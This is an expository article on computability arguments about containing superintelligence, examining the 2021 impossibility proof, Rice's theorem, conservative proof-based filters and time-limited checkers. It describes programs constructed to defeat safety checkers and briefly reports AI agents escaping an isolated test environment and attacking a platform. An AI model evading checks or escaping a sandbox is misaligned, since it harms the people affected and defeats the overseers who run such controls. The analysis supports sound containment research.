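# Conservative filters and total deciders in proofs that superintelligence cannot be contained

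## Programs, halting and undecidable questions

In discussions of AI risk, containment means keeping a powerful program from harming people, either by cutting it off from the outside world or by working out what it will do before anyone lets it act. This program is usually a superintelligence, a hypothetical entity that the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in 2014 as smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether running it will harm humans, and concluded that total containment is impossible in principle.

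In the impossibility proof, a superintelligent machine is containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. A strategy that blocks every program prevents all harm but fails this definition, because it also blocks harmless programs. A conservative filter, which admits a program only when it has a proof that the program is harmless, fails too, because it will refuse some harmless programs for which it has no proof. The impossibility proof rules out a strategy that meets the definition exactly, but it does not rule out the filter. Explaining why requires a few results about programs, most of them from the 1930s to the 1950s.

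### Programs as inputs to other programs

A program here is a finite text of instructions, and its input is another finite text that the instructions work on. Mathematicians usually make this precise with the Turing machine, an imaginary device with an endless tape of symbols. At each step it reads one symbol, writes another in its place, changes its internal state and moves one square left or right. According to the Church-Turing thesis, which nearly everyone in the field accepts, this simple device can compute anything that any algorithm can.

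A program is a text, so one program can be the input to another. A universal machine takes the text of any program T and an input I, and produces whatever T would have produced on I. A laptop does roughly the same with the software its owner installs. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent program can do at least as much as a universal machine, and that its input is the state of the world. They use these assumptions to apply theorems about programs in general to superintelligence.

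### The halting problem

The halting problem is to tell, from a program's text and its input, whether the program will finish or run forever. A total decider for it would be a procedure that stops with the correct answer for every program and every input. No such procedure exists. Hamkins and Nenu (2024) set out the usual proof in one paragraph of *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*

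Suppose someone has a total decider D. Then we can write a program q that takes the text of a program p as input and runs D to check whether p would halt when given its own text. If D outputs "halts", q loops forever. If D outputs "runs forever", q stops at once. When q is run on its own text, it either halts or runs forever. If it halts, D must have output "runs forever". If it runs forever, D must have output "halts". D is wrong in both cases, so it is not a total decider.

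The argument relies only on D always stopping and always being right, so a cleverer algorithm or a faster computer makes no difference. Stephen Kleene gave the self-referential argument in 1952 and Martin Davis named the halting problem in 1958, though Alan Turing had already proved a closely related question undecidable. Textbooks commonly credit the halting result to Turing's 1936 paper, but Hamkins and Nenu point out that neither the problem nor this proof appears there, and that Turing designed his machines to run forever.

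"Undecidable" describes a yes-or-no question about an infinite family of cases, not any single case. People often work out whether a particular program halts, sometimes with great effort. The most thorough example is *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025), which determined whether each Turing machine with five internal states and two symbols halts when started on a blank tape. After the team removed redundant machines, 181,385,789 remained. They wrote a series of partial deciders, each of which worked for some large family of machines, and these settled all but 13. The last 13 needed individual proofs that they never halt. A proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, verified the entire result. In 2021 Alfonseca and colleagues had cited about 40 five-state machines of unknown status as a sign of how hard such questions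 are. Those cases are now settled, but the halting problem is still undecidable, because no finite set of partial deciders can settle machines of every size.

### What waiting can confirm

Running a program for long enough will show that it halts, if it does, but cannot show that it never halts. The number of steps a program took to halt is a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a second person can check by running the program for that many steps. The halting programs therefore form a confirmable set, meaning that some procedure recognises every member in finite time, though it may run forever on non-members. Decidability is a stronger condition, which requires a procedure that always stops and correctly determines whether something belongs to the set.

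Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves that the confirmable sets are exactly the sets with checkable certificates. A procedure can confirm that something is a member by trying every possible certificate in turn until one passes. Conversely, if a procedure recognises members, its running time on a member can serve as that member's certificate.

The set of programs that run forever is not confirmable. If it were, one could alternate steps of the procedure that recognises halting programs with steps of the one that recognises endless programs. Every program either halts or runs forever, so one of the two would eventually respond. Together they would be a total decider for halting, which cannot exist. Pérez-Acle compares this to watching a kettle, where waiting can show that it boils but not that it never will.

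Many endless runs can be recognised, even though halting is undecidable in general. If a machine returns to an earlier configuration, with exactly the same state, tape and position, it must repeat itself forever, and Hamkins and Nenu note that a procedure can detect this when it happens. Detection may take a long time. One of the 13 difficult five-state machines settles into its loop only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps, which would take over 10^35 years at a billion steps a second. The programs that are hard to recognise are those that run forever without repeating.

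Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742 and is still open, is that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. A program can test these numbers in order and halt if it finds a counterexample, so it halts only if the conjecture is false. Blanchard and colleagues describe a Turing machine with just 25 states that does this search. No counterexample is known below 4 × 10^18, but this does not rule out a larger one.

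They also describe a 744-state machine that halts only if the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of the primes, is false. Until recently nobody knew whether it would halt. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a formally verified proof of the hypothesis, as the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) records, so the machine runs forever. Running the machine could never have established this, but the proof did, and a proof is a finite certificate. Some endless runs therefore have certificates. The theorem rules out a checkable system of certificates that covers all endless runs and never certifies a program that halts.

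### Reductions and Rice's theorem

Once one question is known to be undecidable, others can be proved undecidable by reduction, a mechanical translation that turns each instance of one question into an instance of another with the same answer. One example is the question Turing himself proved undecidable, whether a program will ever print a particular symbol. Any program and input can be translated into a new program that behaves identically, except that just before halting it prints a star, a symbol the original never uses. The new program prints a star exactly when the old one halts. Anyone with a total decider for star-printing could therefore decide halting by applying it to the translated program. Halting is undecidable, so no such decider can exist.

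A reduction has to translate the question already known to be hard into the new one. Reductions also carry over the finer distinction between answers that can be confirmed and answers that cannot. In the example, the programs that never print a star correspond to the programs that never halt, so a procedure that could confirm the absence of stars could also confirm that a program never halts, which no procedure can do for every such program. The 2021 containment proof is a reduction of this kind, with a harmful act in place of printing a star.

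Henry Gordon Rice published a much more general result in 1953, about the functions that programs compute. A program's function is its pairing of inputs with outputs, including which inputs produce no output because the program never finishes. Programs with quite different texts can compute the same function. Rice's theorem is that if a property depends only on the function computed, and some programs have it while others lack it, no total decider can tell from a program's text whether the program has that property.

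*A Programming Language Oriented Approach to Computability* (2014) sketches the proof, which is a reduction from halting. Suppose a program that runs forever on every input lacks the property, and let x be a program that has it. (If the program that runs forever has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property.) For any program T and input I, we can write a new program that first runs T on I, discards the result, and then runs x on its own input. If T halts on I, the new program computes the same function as x and so has the property. If T never halts on I, the new program runs forever on every input and so lacks the property. A decider for the property could therefore be used to decide whether T halts on I.

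Rice's theorem covers only non-trivial properties that depend solely on the function a program computes, but it is often stated more broadly. Alfonseca and colleagues write that any non-trivial property of a Turing machine is undecidable, and offer "harm humans" as an example. Yet having fewer than ten states is a non-trivial property, and it can be decided by counting the states. Whether a machine halts within a thousand steps can be decided by running it for a thousand steps. Neither property depends only on the function computed, so the theorem does not apply to them. Nor does it apply directly to harm, because two programs that never return an answer compute the same function, the one with no outputs, even if one sits idle and the other does damage as it runs.

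Pérez-Acle supplies the relevant version. If a rule judges programs only by their visible actions, and permits some programs and forbids others, then no total decider exists for it. The side of the rule that contains the silent program, which never does anything visible, is not even confirmable. The proof is again by reduction. One can build a program that silently runs T on I and, if that ever finishes, behaves like some program from the other side. As long as T keeps running, this program is indistinguishable from the silent one. If harm consists of visible acts, the silent program is harmless, so harmless programs are not confirmable. Harmful programs are confirmable, because observing a harmful act is enough to confirm that a program is harmful.

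### Three demands on a checker

A checker receives programs and admits some of them as harmless. It is sound if it never admits a harmful program, and complete if it admits every harmless one. A total decider is sound and complete, and it also stops with a verdict on every program. Checkers that meet only some of these three requirements are easy to build if they can use a sealed simulation that reproduces the real run exactly.

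| Checker | Sound | Complete | Always stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse every program | Yes | No | Yes |
| Admit every program | No | Yes | Yes |
| Simulate the program; admit it if it finishes without harm, refuse it if harm occurs | Yes | No | No |
| Simulate for an hour; admit only if it has finished without harm | Yes | No | Yes |
| Simulate for an hour; admit unless harm has occurred | No | Yes | Yes |

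A filter can easily meet two of the demands by refusing every program, which is useless, or by admitting every program, which is reckless. Simulating each program with no time limit looks more serious but meets fewer of the demands. The simulation never gives a wrong answer, but it never finishes on a harmless program that runs forever, so the filter never admits that program.

A checker for harmlessness must give up either soundness or completeness, even if it is allowed to run forever on some programs without reaching a verdict. A checker with both properties would eventually admit every harmless program and no others, so it would be a procedure for confirming harmlessness, and no such procedure exists. Halting is different, because a checker can run each program and admit it if it halts.

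People who verify software have long worked under this constraint. *The pitfalls of verifying floating-point computations* describes it as well known that no verification method can be sound, complete, automatic and sure to terminate all at once, unless the program's memory is finite. Every real computer falls under this exception. A machine with m bits of memory has at most 2^m configurations, and once it has run for longer than that it must have repeated one, so in principle a checker can run the program for that long and see what it does. But 300 bits already allow more configurations than there are atoms in the observable universe. Pérez-Acle shows that any checker that is always right about whether such programs ever perform a forbidden act must, on some of them, take a number of steps that grows roughly in proportion to 2^m.

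Engineers often keep soundness and termination and give up completeness. A common example is a type system, the set of rules by which a compiler rejects a program that might, for example, try to multiply a number by a name. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) observes that the type systems in practical use are sound but not complete, citing a function that applies its argument to itself. Common type systems reject that function, although it works correctly when its argument is the function that returns whatever it receives.

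## Containment defined as an exact decision

Alfonseca and colleagues define containment so strictly that a control strategy does not qualify if it occasionally blocks a harmless program. Such a strategy could still be useful, just as a type system is useful to programmers even if it occasionally rejects a correct program. The researchers' impossibility proof fails under a weaker definition that allows these errors.

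### The functions Harm and Control

In their model, a superintelligent machine has a program R and receives an input D, the state of the world. The machine acts on the world according to R(D), the output of R on D. Two functions together would contain it. Harm(R, D) returns TRUE if running R on D will harm humans and FALSE if it will not. Control(R, D) calls Harm, disables the run if the answer is TRUE and allows it if the answer is FALSE.

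This definition of containment requires Harm to be a total decider. Alfonseca and colleagues grant that people can write a perfectly reliable set of control strategies in a precise programming language. Those strategies would have to include a specification of harm, so the argument does not depend on harm being vague.

Control allows a run "if and only if it does not harm humans". The "only if" requires Control to be sound, meaning it never allows a harmful run, and the "if" requires it to be complete, meaning it allows every harmless one. The prose definition of "containable" also requires both, with completeness required by the words "and allows it otherwise".

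The prose is looser than the functions, though, because it refers to reasons for predicting harm. Suppose a guard simulates a program for an hour, finds no harm and has no other evidence. The guard then has no reason to predict harm, so on a literal reading the strategy should allow the program, even if it would do harm in the second hour. Such a strategy is easy to build but unsound. Alfonseca and colleagues evidently mean something stricter, since Control depends on whether the run will in fact harm humans. Still, their wording allows unresolved cases by default, whereas a conservative filter blocks them.

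In a 2016 preprint, Alfonseca and colleagues called containment impossible in principle. In the published version of 2021, they kept the same functions and theorem but narrowed the claim to "total containment" and added that the best case is an arbitrarily small but positive error rate.

### The reduction from halting

The proof uses a short program, HaltHarm(T, I), which takes a Turing machine T and an input I. HaltHarm first runs T on I. If that run finishes, it calls HarmHumans(), a routine that harms humans and takes a finite time. If T never halts on I, HaltHarm never reaches the call, so it does harm exactly when T halts on I.

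Theorem 1 of the paper is that the harming problem is undecidable. Someone who had the function Harm could find out whether T halts on I by giving Harm the program HaltHarm with the input (T, I). TRUE would mean that T halts, and FALSE would mean that it runs forever. They would not have to run HaltHarm, so the test would harm nobody. Harm would thus provide a total decider for halting, which cannot exist.

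| T on input I | HaltHarm on (T, I) | Correct decision | Requirement behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halts | Harmful | Block | Soundness |
| Runs forever | Harmless | Allow | Completeness |

The contradiction requires the checker to be both sound and complete. A checker that refuses HaltHarm for every T and I is sound, and one that always admits it is complete, but neither checker's answers show whether T halts on I. If a checker is sound but not complete, admitting HaltHarm on (T, I) shows that T never halts on I, but refusing it doesn't show that T halts. Such a checker can admit HaltHarm for many machines that someone can prove run forever, but not for every machine that runs forever.

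Corollary 3, that the containment problem is incomputable, follows from Theorem 1 only because Control must be exact. Control calls Harm, which does not exist, but that alone does not rule out building Control in another way. However it was built, an exact Control would reveal what Harm should have returned, because it would disable every harmful run and allow every harmless one. If Control could disable some harmless runs, a disabled run would no longer imply harm, and this argument would fail.

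Alfonseca and colleagues also argue that a solution to the harming problem must simulate R(D) in isolation, since the test itself must not hurt anyone. The theorem does not need this premise, because it rules out total deciders of every kind. The premise is also doubtful. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes, whose behaviour anyone can predict by reading it.

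### Whether HaltHarm is harmless while T runs

The second row of the table requires HaltHarm to do no harm while T is running. Alfonseca and colleagues justify this by pointing out that a Turing machine is isolated from the external world. That is true of the mathematical object, but HaltHarm runs T inside a machine that can act on the world.

Kang and Kim (2026) state the reduction's requirements more carefully in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*. (Π₁ stands for claims about every case, and Σ₁ for claims that some case exists.) First, there must be a harmful program Q, one that can violate the specification. Otherwise, a checker that admits every program is always right. Second, simulating any Turing machine before running Q must neither cause a violation nor prevent Q from causing one afterwards. Under these conditions, whether a program is harmful is undecidable.

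It is usually easy to ensure that the simulation causes no violation, because whoever constructs HaltHarm also chooses how it runs T. An interpreter can give T only a tape, with no instruction that reaches a network or a motor. The reduction still fails under some specifications. If a specification counts any run longer than an hour as harm, perhaps because of the electricity used, then HaltHarm is harmful whether or not T halts, so deciding whether HaltHarm is harmful no longer decides whether T halts.

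The requirement that Q can still do harm afterwards is more of an idealisation. Some Turing machines halt only after more steps than any computer could perform before the stars burn out, by which time no humans would be left to harm. The proof treats the call to HarmHumans() as equally harmful however late it comes. This matches the endless tape and unlimited running time, which are also idealisations, but it means the undecidability depends on setting no time limit on harm. If only harm within the next thousand years counts, and computers have a maximum speed, the number of relevant steps is finite. A total decider then exists, and the remaining question is how long it takes to run.

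### Every program, or one program on every input

The proof of Theorem 1 shows that no decider can handle even one fixed program, HaltHarm, on all its inputs (T, I). In this respect it establishes more than the usual summary of the theorem, which is that no procedure can judge every program.

Undecidability does not apply to a single program on a single input. A procedure that just prints the correct answer is a total decider for that case, even if nobody knows which answer to print. CSER's reply relies on the difference between arbitrary and particular programs. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Similarly, engineers routinely predict some consequences of running a specific piece of code, and they can write code to make this easier.

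The reply works for programs whose behaviour depends mainly on their own text, but it is inadequate for a program that carries out whatever instructions arrive in its input. A command interpreter connected to a dangerous device is a particular program, and engineers may understand every line of it, but no total decider can determine which inputs will lead it to do harm. The dispute therefore depends on whether a superintelligence would resemble such an interpreter.

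Assumption 2 of the 2021 paper is supposed to establish the resemblance. Since R and D are arbitrarily complex, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that R can simulate a universal Turing machine and that D includes every input a universal machine can run. They also assume that the language of R contains at least one explicit operation, HarmHumans(), that harms humans in finite time. They derive Corollary 3 from Assumption 2 and Theorem 1.

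These assumptions describe what R can do, but the inference needs a premise about what R will do. For the harm question about a fixed R to be as hard as the halting problem, there must be a mechanical way to turn each pair (T, I) into an input D on which R runs T on I and then does harm if the run finishes. For example, a program could simulate any Turing machine it receives and print the result without ever calling HarmHumans(), even though its language includes that operation. This program satisfies every clause of Assumption 2. If calling HarmHumans() is the only thing that counts as harm, a reader can see from the program's text that it is harmless on every input.

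Alfonseca and colleagues support the assumption with Turing's remark that a person who follows written rules exactly, using only pencil, rubber and paper, is in effect a universal machine. But a clerk who works through HaltHarm on paper and reaches the call to HarmHumans() has written down the name of a harmful act without committing it. CSER argues that people could in principle execute any program by hand but the ones they do execute follow some logic, and that an AI system could likewise be engineered not to execute arbitrary subroutines. Alfonseca and colleagues reject restricting programs in this way, arguing that a superintelligence limited to verifiable programs could not help with the hardest problems.

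I therefore think the corollary is best read as a claim about procedures that must be right for every program in a universal language, or for an obedient interpreter on every input.

 It does not show that any particular superintelligence is uncontainable. For that, someone would have to establish how the particular program uses its inputs.

### Fox's objection to Rice's theorem

In a second argument in the 2021 paper, Alfonseca and colleagues apply Rice's theorem to the properties "harm humans" and "display superintelligence", and conclude that people may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived. Fox (2024) objects in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that the theorem does not in general settle such questions.

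Fox calls any set of Turing machines a "trait". A trait is semantic if it depends only on the function a machine computes, and syntactic otherwise. Rice's theorem shows that all non-trivial semantic traits are undecidable, but it does not apply to syntactic ones.

Fox thinks intelligence is probably syntactic because it depends partly on speed. If ChatGPT had taken a year to answer each query, its answers might have been just as impressive, but people would have been less inclined to call it intelligent. Two machines can compute the same function at very different speeds, so a property that depends on speed is not a property of the function.

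The argument about containment is similar. Fox requires that a contained machine neither output classified information nor leak it while computing, where classified information is information that would endanger people if it spread. For any contained machine, one can build a copy that first writes a classified string on its tape, erases it, and then proceeds exactly as the original does. The two machines compute the same function, but anyone watching the copy's tape can read the string. Containment in this sense is therefore syntactic, and Fox concludes that it may or may not be decidable. Fox accepts that if harm depended on the output alone, as Alfonseca and colleagues suppose, it would be semantic and Rice's theorem would apply.

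A syntactic trait can still be undecidable. One example is printing a star at some point during a run, which is syntactic because a machine can erase the star before it finishes. Fox offers a partial test for such cases. A trait is undecidable if it consists of all the machines that compute one or more particular functions, plus a finite but nonzero number of other machines. Correcting a decider for this finite list of extras would give a decider for a semantic trait. The test does not apply to containment, because every contained machine has a leaky copy that computes the same function, so there is no function for which all the machines are contained.

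None of this affects Theorem 1, which reduces halting to harm directly and does not assume that harm depends on the function a program computes. Kang and Kim state explicitly that they use the construction from textbook proofs of Rice's theorem but not the theorem itself, because escaping from a sandbox is a property of a program's run, not of the function it computes.

The direct reduction even works for a version of Fox's own trait. Suppose that leaking means writing a particular classified string on the tape. For any T and I, one can build a machine that ignores its own input, runs T on I using symbols that do not occur in the string, and writes the string if T halts. This machine leaks exactly when T halts on I, so containment in this sense is undecidable even though it is syntactic. Fox's objection is correct about Rice's theorem, but harm remains undecidable. The objection is a more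 serious problem for the claim about recognising intelligence. If speed counts towards intelligence, a machine that has to run T before it can start thinking may be too slow to qualify, and the same reduction no longer works.

More recent work still relies on Rice's theorem. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) defines an alignment property as a set of functions, arguing that safety concerns what a system does, not its source code. But what a system does includes actions along the way that leave no trace in its final output, and this definition leaves them out. Pérez-Acle's theorem about visible actions covers them and has the same conclusion.

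### What a deadline changes

A time limit can apply to the checker or to the program, and the two have very different effects.

Suppose first that only the checker has a limit. It runs a program on one candidate input after another, looking for one that makes the program do harm, and after some number of failures it stops and reports that it found nothing. Kang and Kim prove that every such search passes infinitely many harmful programs, even if a model trained on every known exploit proposes the candidates. If the search missed only finitely many, someone could list them, and the search together with the list would be a total decider, which cannot exist. With better candidates, the search finds more of the harmful programs in a given time, but a failed search is still not evidence that covers every case.

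Now suppose the limit applies to the program, so that only harm within its first N steps counts. Pérez-Acle shows that this makes an exact decision possible again, since a checker can run any program for N steps and see whether it causes harm. But no exact decider can be much faster than this on every program.

The proof adapts the argument that showed halting to be undecidable. Let B be a decider that is always right about whether a program is harmful in its first N steps. One can write a program d that obtains its own text and runs B on it with the limit N. If B answers "harmless", d performs the forbidden act, and if B answers "harmful", d stops without doing anything. Either answer is wrong if d gets it with enough time left to act. Since B is always right, its answer must come too late, so B takes about N steps.

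"About" allows for the cost of running B inside another program. If B takes t steps on d, and the input to B is ℓ bits long, Pérez-Acle's bound is

c · g(t + ℓ) ≥ N − c₀,

where c and c₀ are constants and g measures the overhead of simulation. On standard models of a computer g can be linear, and t must then be at least some fixed fraction of N. If each step of B cost d ten steps, for example, B would need at least roughly N/10 steps. The program d stays short, because the only part that grows with N is the number N itself, written in binary. Doubling the limit adds about one bit to d and roughly doubles the time that B must spend on it.

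Pérez-Acle also ran the construction, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps and eight checkers, each tested on the program written against it. With the limit at 1,024, one checker simulates a program for 512 steps, half the limit, and needs 513 steps to answer. During the simulated steps, d only waits for its own copy of the checker to finish, so the checker answers "harmless". The real d receives this answer after 513 steps and performs the forbidden act at step 515, well within the limit. A checker that simulates all 1,024 steps needs 1,025 to answer. It also answers "harmless", correctly, because d is still waiting at step 1,024.

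| Checker | Answer about its own adversary | Adversary's conduct by step 1,024 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulate 1,024 steps | Harmless | Still waiting | Correct |
| Simulate 512 steps | Harmless | Forbidden act at step 515 | Admits a harmful program |
| Always answer "harmless" | Harmless | Forbidden act | Admits a harmful program |
| Refuse any text containing the forbidden operation | Harmful | Nothing | False refusal |
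| Always answer "harmful" | Harmful | Nothing | False refusal |

The full simulation was right at all eight limits. The other seven checkers were wrong at all eight, but they made different kinds of errors. The checker that searches the text for the forbidden operation is fast but wrongly refuses a harmless program, so it is a sound filter but a poor exact decider.

The correct answer in the first row, "harmless", covers only 1,024 steps. If nobody stops d at the deadline, it will receive its answer just afterwards and perform the forbidden act. An exact decision about a limited run is therefore a reason to allow the run only if something reliably enforces the limit.

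These are worst-case results, and ordinary programs are much easier to check. Pérez-Acle found that 1.6 per cent of 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions were harmful. An 8-step test missed 30.2 per cent of the harmful programs at the longest length, but a 64-step test missed only two in the whole sample and a 128-step test missed none. Random programs rarely delay the forbidden act for long, but an author who knows the checker can write a program that delays it for as long as necessary to avoid detection. Containment is meant to deal with authors this capable.

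The finite memory of real computers also sets a deadline of about 2^m steps for a program with m bits of memory. At a billion steps a second, 2^40 steps take about 18 minutes and 2^64 take about 585 years, and real machines have billions of bits. An always-correct checker must sometimes take about this long. Pérez-Acle adds that, to be right about every program with m bits of memory, a checker must use more than m − c bits, for some constant c. Otherwise a program with m bits would have room to run the checker on itself and do the opposite of what the checker predicts.

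Gumbau Mezquita argues that finiteness does not make containment decidable for a system that may change its own configuration. The argument uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no procedure can confirm every logical statement that is true in all finite structures. Trakhtenbrot's proof describes a machine's run as a finite grid of times and tape positions, and constructs a statement that is true in some finite grid exactly when the machine halts. A checker can deal with any one finite configuration, but a guarantee covering all of them is as hard to obtain as one for unlimited machines. This matters if a system can keep acquiring memory or time, but it does not rule out a decision about one computer with a fixed memory and an enforced deadline.

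For such a computer, the obvious alternative to deciding in advance is to run the program in a sandbox for N steps and block the forbidden act if the program attempts it. This takes about N steps, and Pérez-Acle shows that in the worst case no always-correct advance check can be faster by more than a constant factor. But the sandbox has to cover every way out. Kang and Kim describe how OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment in July 2026 through its package registry, the only component with any internet access. About 700 of them then attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The operators had tested the environment, but the agents combined weaknesses that no test had covered.

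A check that is substantially faster than the sandbox on every program must give a wrong answer or decline to answer on some of them.

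## A filter that may refuse harmless programs

The basic algorithm for a conservative filter is a few lines long. It admits a program only with a proof that the program is harmless, and it does not have to determine which of the programs it refuses would have done harm.

### The algorithm

The filter starts from a specification, which translates the claim "program p, run on input x, never performs a harmful act" into a sentence of a formal language, Safe(p, x). The filter also needs a proof system for such sentences and a procedure, Check(p, x, c), that determines whether any finite text c is a valid proof of Safe(p, x). Check always stops, because c has finitely many lines and Check only has to test whether each line follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule.

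Listing all finite texts in order of length gives each one a number, so the filter can try them in turn. One version tries the first k texts and then gives up:

```
Filter(p, x, k)
    for c = 1, 2, 3, ..., k
        if Check(p, x, c) = TRUE
            admit p on x, and stop
    refuse p on x
```

The other version has no k and never reaches the last line. It admits the program if it finds a proof, and until then it keeps searching and the program does not run. Pérez-Acle uses "total interface" for the version that always stops and "partial interface" for the one that may search forever. A program that waits forever is in effect refused, although the operator never learns that the wait is permanent. The operator can end some of these waits by running the program in a sealed simulation during the search. If harm occurs in the simulation, the filter permanently rejects the program.

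Both versions are sound as long as the proof system never proves a false sentence of the form Safe(p, x). An admitted program has a proof, so the sentence is true and the program is harmless. Raising k can let in more harmless programs but never a harmful one. The limited searches for exploits that Kang and Kim studied pass a program when time runs out, whereas the filter refuses it.

Trying texts in order is far too slow, since there are 2^L texts of L bits. A practical filter would require each program to be submitted with a proof, and would run Check once. The submitter need not be trustworthy, because Check rejects invalid proofs.

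The filter must write the sentence Safe(p, x) itself, though, because submitters who word their own theorems could prove something that only looks like Safe(p, x). *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) gives an example in the proof language Lean. Its statement looks like Goldbach's conjecture, but replaces the exact equation with a truncated difference, which lets the primes 3 and 3 satisfy it for every even number from 6 upwards. All six proof-checking kernels correctly accepted the proof, because the statement is true, but it is not Goldbach's conjecture. In an audit of 999,998 even numbers, 3 + 3 equalled only one of them.

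### Three runs of HaltHarm

HaltHarm(T, I), the program in the 2021 proof, runs the machine T on the input I and then harms humans if T halts. Proving that HaltHarm is harmless on (T, I) therefore amounts to proving that T never halts on I. Whether the filter allows HaltHarm depends on T.

Suppose T writes three symbols and halts. Then HaltHarm is harmful, so Safe(HaltHarm, (T, I)) is false and a sound proof system cannot prove it. The filter with a limit refuses the program after k attempts. The waiting filter searches forever unless it also simulates HaltHarm, in which case it reaches the call to HarmHumans() almost immediately.

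Now suppose T moves one square right, moves back, and repeats this without changing any symbol. After two steps it returns to its starting configuration, so it will repeat those steps forever and HaltHarm will never reach the harmful call. This proof is short, so both versions of the filter admit the program. A simple scan for forbidden instructions would reject it because its text contains HarmHumans().

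Less obvious cases are often proved by finding a set of configurations that includes the starting one, includes no halting one, and is closed, meaning that no step of the machine leads out of it. The machine can then never halt. Blanchard and colleagues built almost all their partial deciders for five-state machines on this idea, and one technique of this kind settled slightly more than 99.87 per cent of the machines, leaving aside simple loops. Some machines need much more work. The formal proof that the machine nicknamed Skelet #17 never halts is almost 7,000 lines long. A filter that looks only for short proofs would refuse HaltHarm on Skelet #17, although a proof exists.

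The filter could even be exact for this family of machines. Blanchard and colleagues proved that every five-state, two-symbol machine that halts from a blank tape does so within 47,176,870 steps. A filter whose proof system includes that theorem can simulate T for that many steps and, if T is still running, conclude that it never halts. It would then admit HaltHarm on every machine in the family that never halts and refuse it on every machine that does. Undecidability rules out an exact filter for machines of every size, but it doesn't force a filter to refuse harmless programs in a restricted class such as this one.

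Let T be the 25-state machine that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. HaltHarm is then harmless exactly when the conjecture is true. Nobody has proved the conjecture, so a filter today refuses the program, and nobody can tell whether this is a false refusal.

| T | HaltHarm on (T, I) | Filter with a limit | Waiting filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halts after three symbols | Harmful | Refuses | Never admits |
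| Steps right and left forever | Harmless | Admits | Admits |
| Searches for a Goldbach counterexample | Harmless if the conjecture is true | Refuses | Admits only if a proof exists |

A refusal in the last row may be temporary. Before November 2026, a filter would have refused HaltHarm on the 744-state machine for the Riemann hypothesis. The communities around Lean and its mathematical library Mathlib have now verified a proof of the hypothesis, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. If someone resubmitted the same program with that proof, the filter would admit it.

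A small change to T can have the same effect. In September 2026, *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破*, on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra had proved a weaker version of Goldbach's conjecture, with a formal verification in Lean. The weaker version states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. (Primes qualify because they have one prime factor, and 8 and 12 qualify because they have three.) HaltHarm is provably harmless if T searches for a counterexample to this weaker claim, but the filter still refuses it if T tests for primes instead. The two programs differ in one subroutine, and an ordinary reader of the code would have no reason to think one more dangerous than the other.

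### Why the 2021 reduction fails

Alfonseca and colleagues derived their contradiction by translating each answer from Harm into an answer about halting. Only half of this translation works with the filter. If the filter admits HaltHarm on (T, I), then T never halts on I. If it refuses, T may halt, or T may run forever without the filter having found a proof. The table has one refusal for a machine that halts and another for a machine that never halts if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Because a refusal doesn't distinguish these cases, the filter does not decide halting, and its existence leads to no contradiction.

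A mirror image of HaltHarm cannot recover the missing half. Such a program would do harm exactly when T runs forever, so T would have to halt if the filter admitted it, but nobody can write one for every T. The harm would have to happen at some definite step, after the program has run only finitely many steps of T, and in general those steps are not enough to tell whether T will run forever.

Another attempt is to run the waiting filter on HaltHarm while also running T on I. If the filter admitted HaltHarm whenever T runs forever on I, the two processes together would decide halting. So for some T and I, T runs forever and HaltHarm is harmless, but the filter never admits it. The reduction therefore shows that the filter refuses some harmless programs, a much weaker result than impossibility. The filter also refuses a program that runs the filter on itself and is written to do the opposite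 of the verdict, and that program stays harmless too.

### Proofs of harm and proofs of harmlessness

The filter errs only on harmless programs, which reflects a difference between harmless and harmful programs. Theorem 1 of Pérez-Acle's paper concerns whether a list of permitted programs or a separate list of forbidden programs can be complete when each list must come with certificates. For a prohibition such as "never perform this act", the list of forbidden programs can be complete, with the step at which each violation happens as its certificate. No sound list of permitted programs can be complete, because harmless programs are not confirmable. Asking only whether harm is decidable misses this difference, because the answer is a single "no" for both lists together.

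Many other requirements lack even this one complete list. Pérez-Acle considers a confidentiality rule under which a program that holds a secret bit must publish the same sequence of values whether the bit is 0 or 1. Suppose a program publishes 0 at once if the secret is 0, but if the secret is 1, it first runs T and publishes 0 only when T halts. If T runs forever, the program leaks the secret, because one sequence contains a 0 and the other is empty. An observer who sees nothing published cannot tell whether the program will never publish or is just slow. Confirming every leak would therefore require confirming every endless run. A complete list of compliant programs presents the same difficulty, because a program that publishes its secret only after T halts complies exactly when T runs forever.

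Observing a program for a finite time also can't establish whether it meets a duty to respond. If the program must eventually answer every request, no finite record covers all the requests it might receive, and no finite wait proves that a missing answer will never come. Pérez-Acle relates this to the First Law of Robotics in Isaac Asimov's stories, which forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Harmful programs can be confirmed as harmful if the specification counts only actions as harm, but not if it also counts omissions without a deadline. A conservative filter can operate under either kind of specification because it needs a proof of compliance, not confirmation of a violation, though proofs that a program will always respond may be harder to find.

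Since harmful acts can be confirmed and harmlessness in general cannot, a filter could instead block only programs that someone has proved harmful. Criminal courts work in roughly this way. This policy never blocks a harmless program, but it is unsound as an advance check because it must at some point let a program run before anyone knows whether it is harmful.

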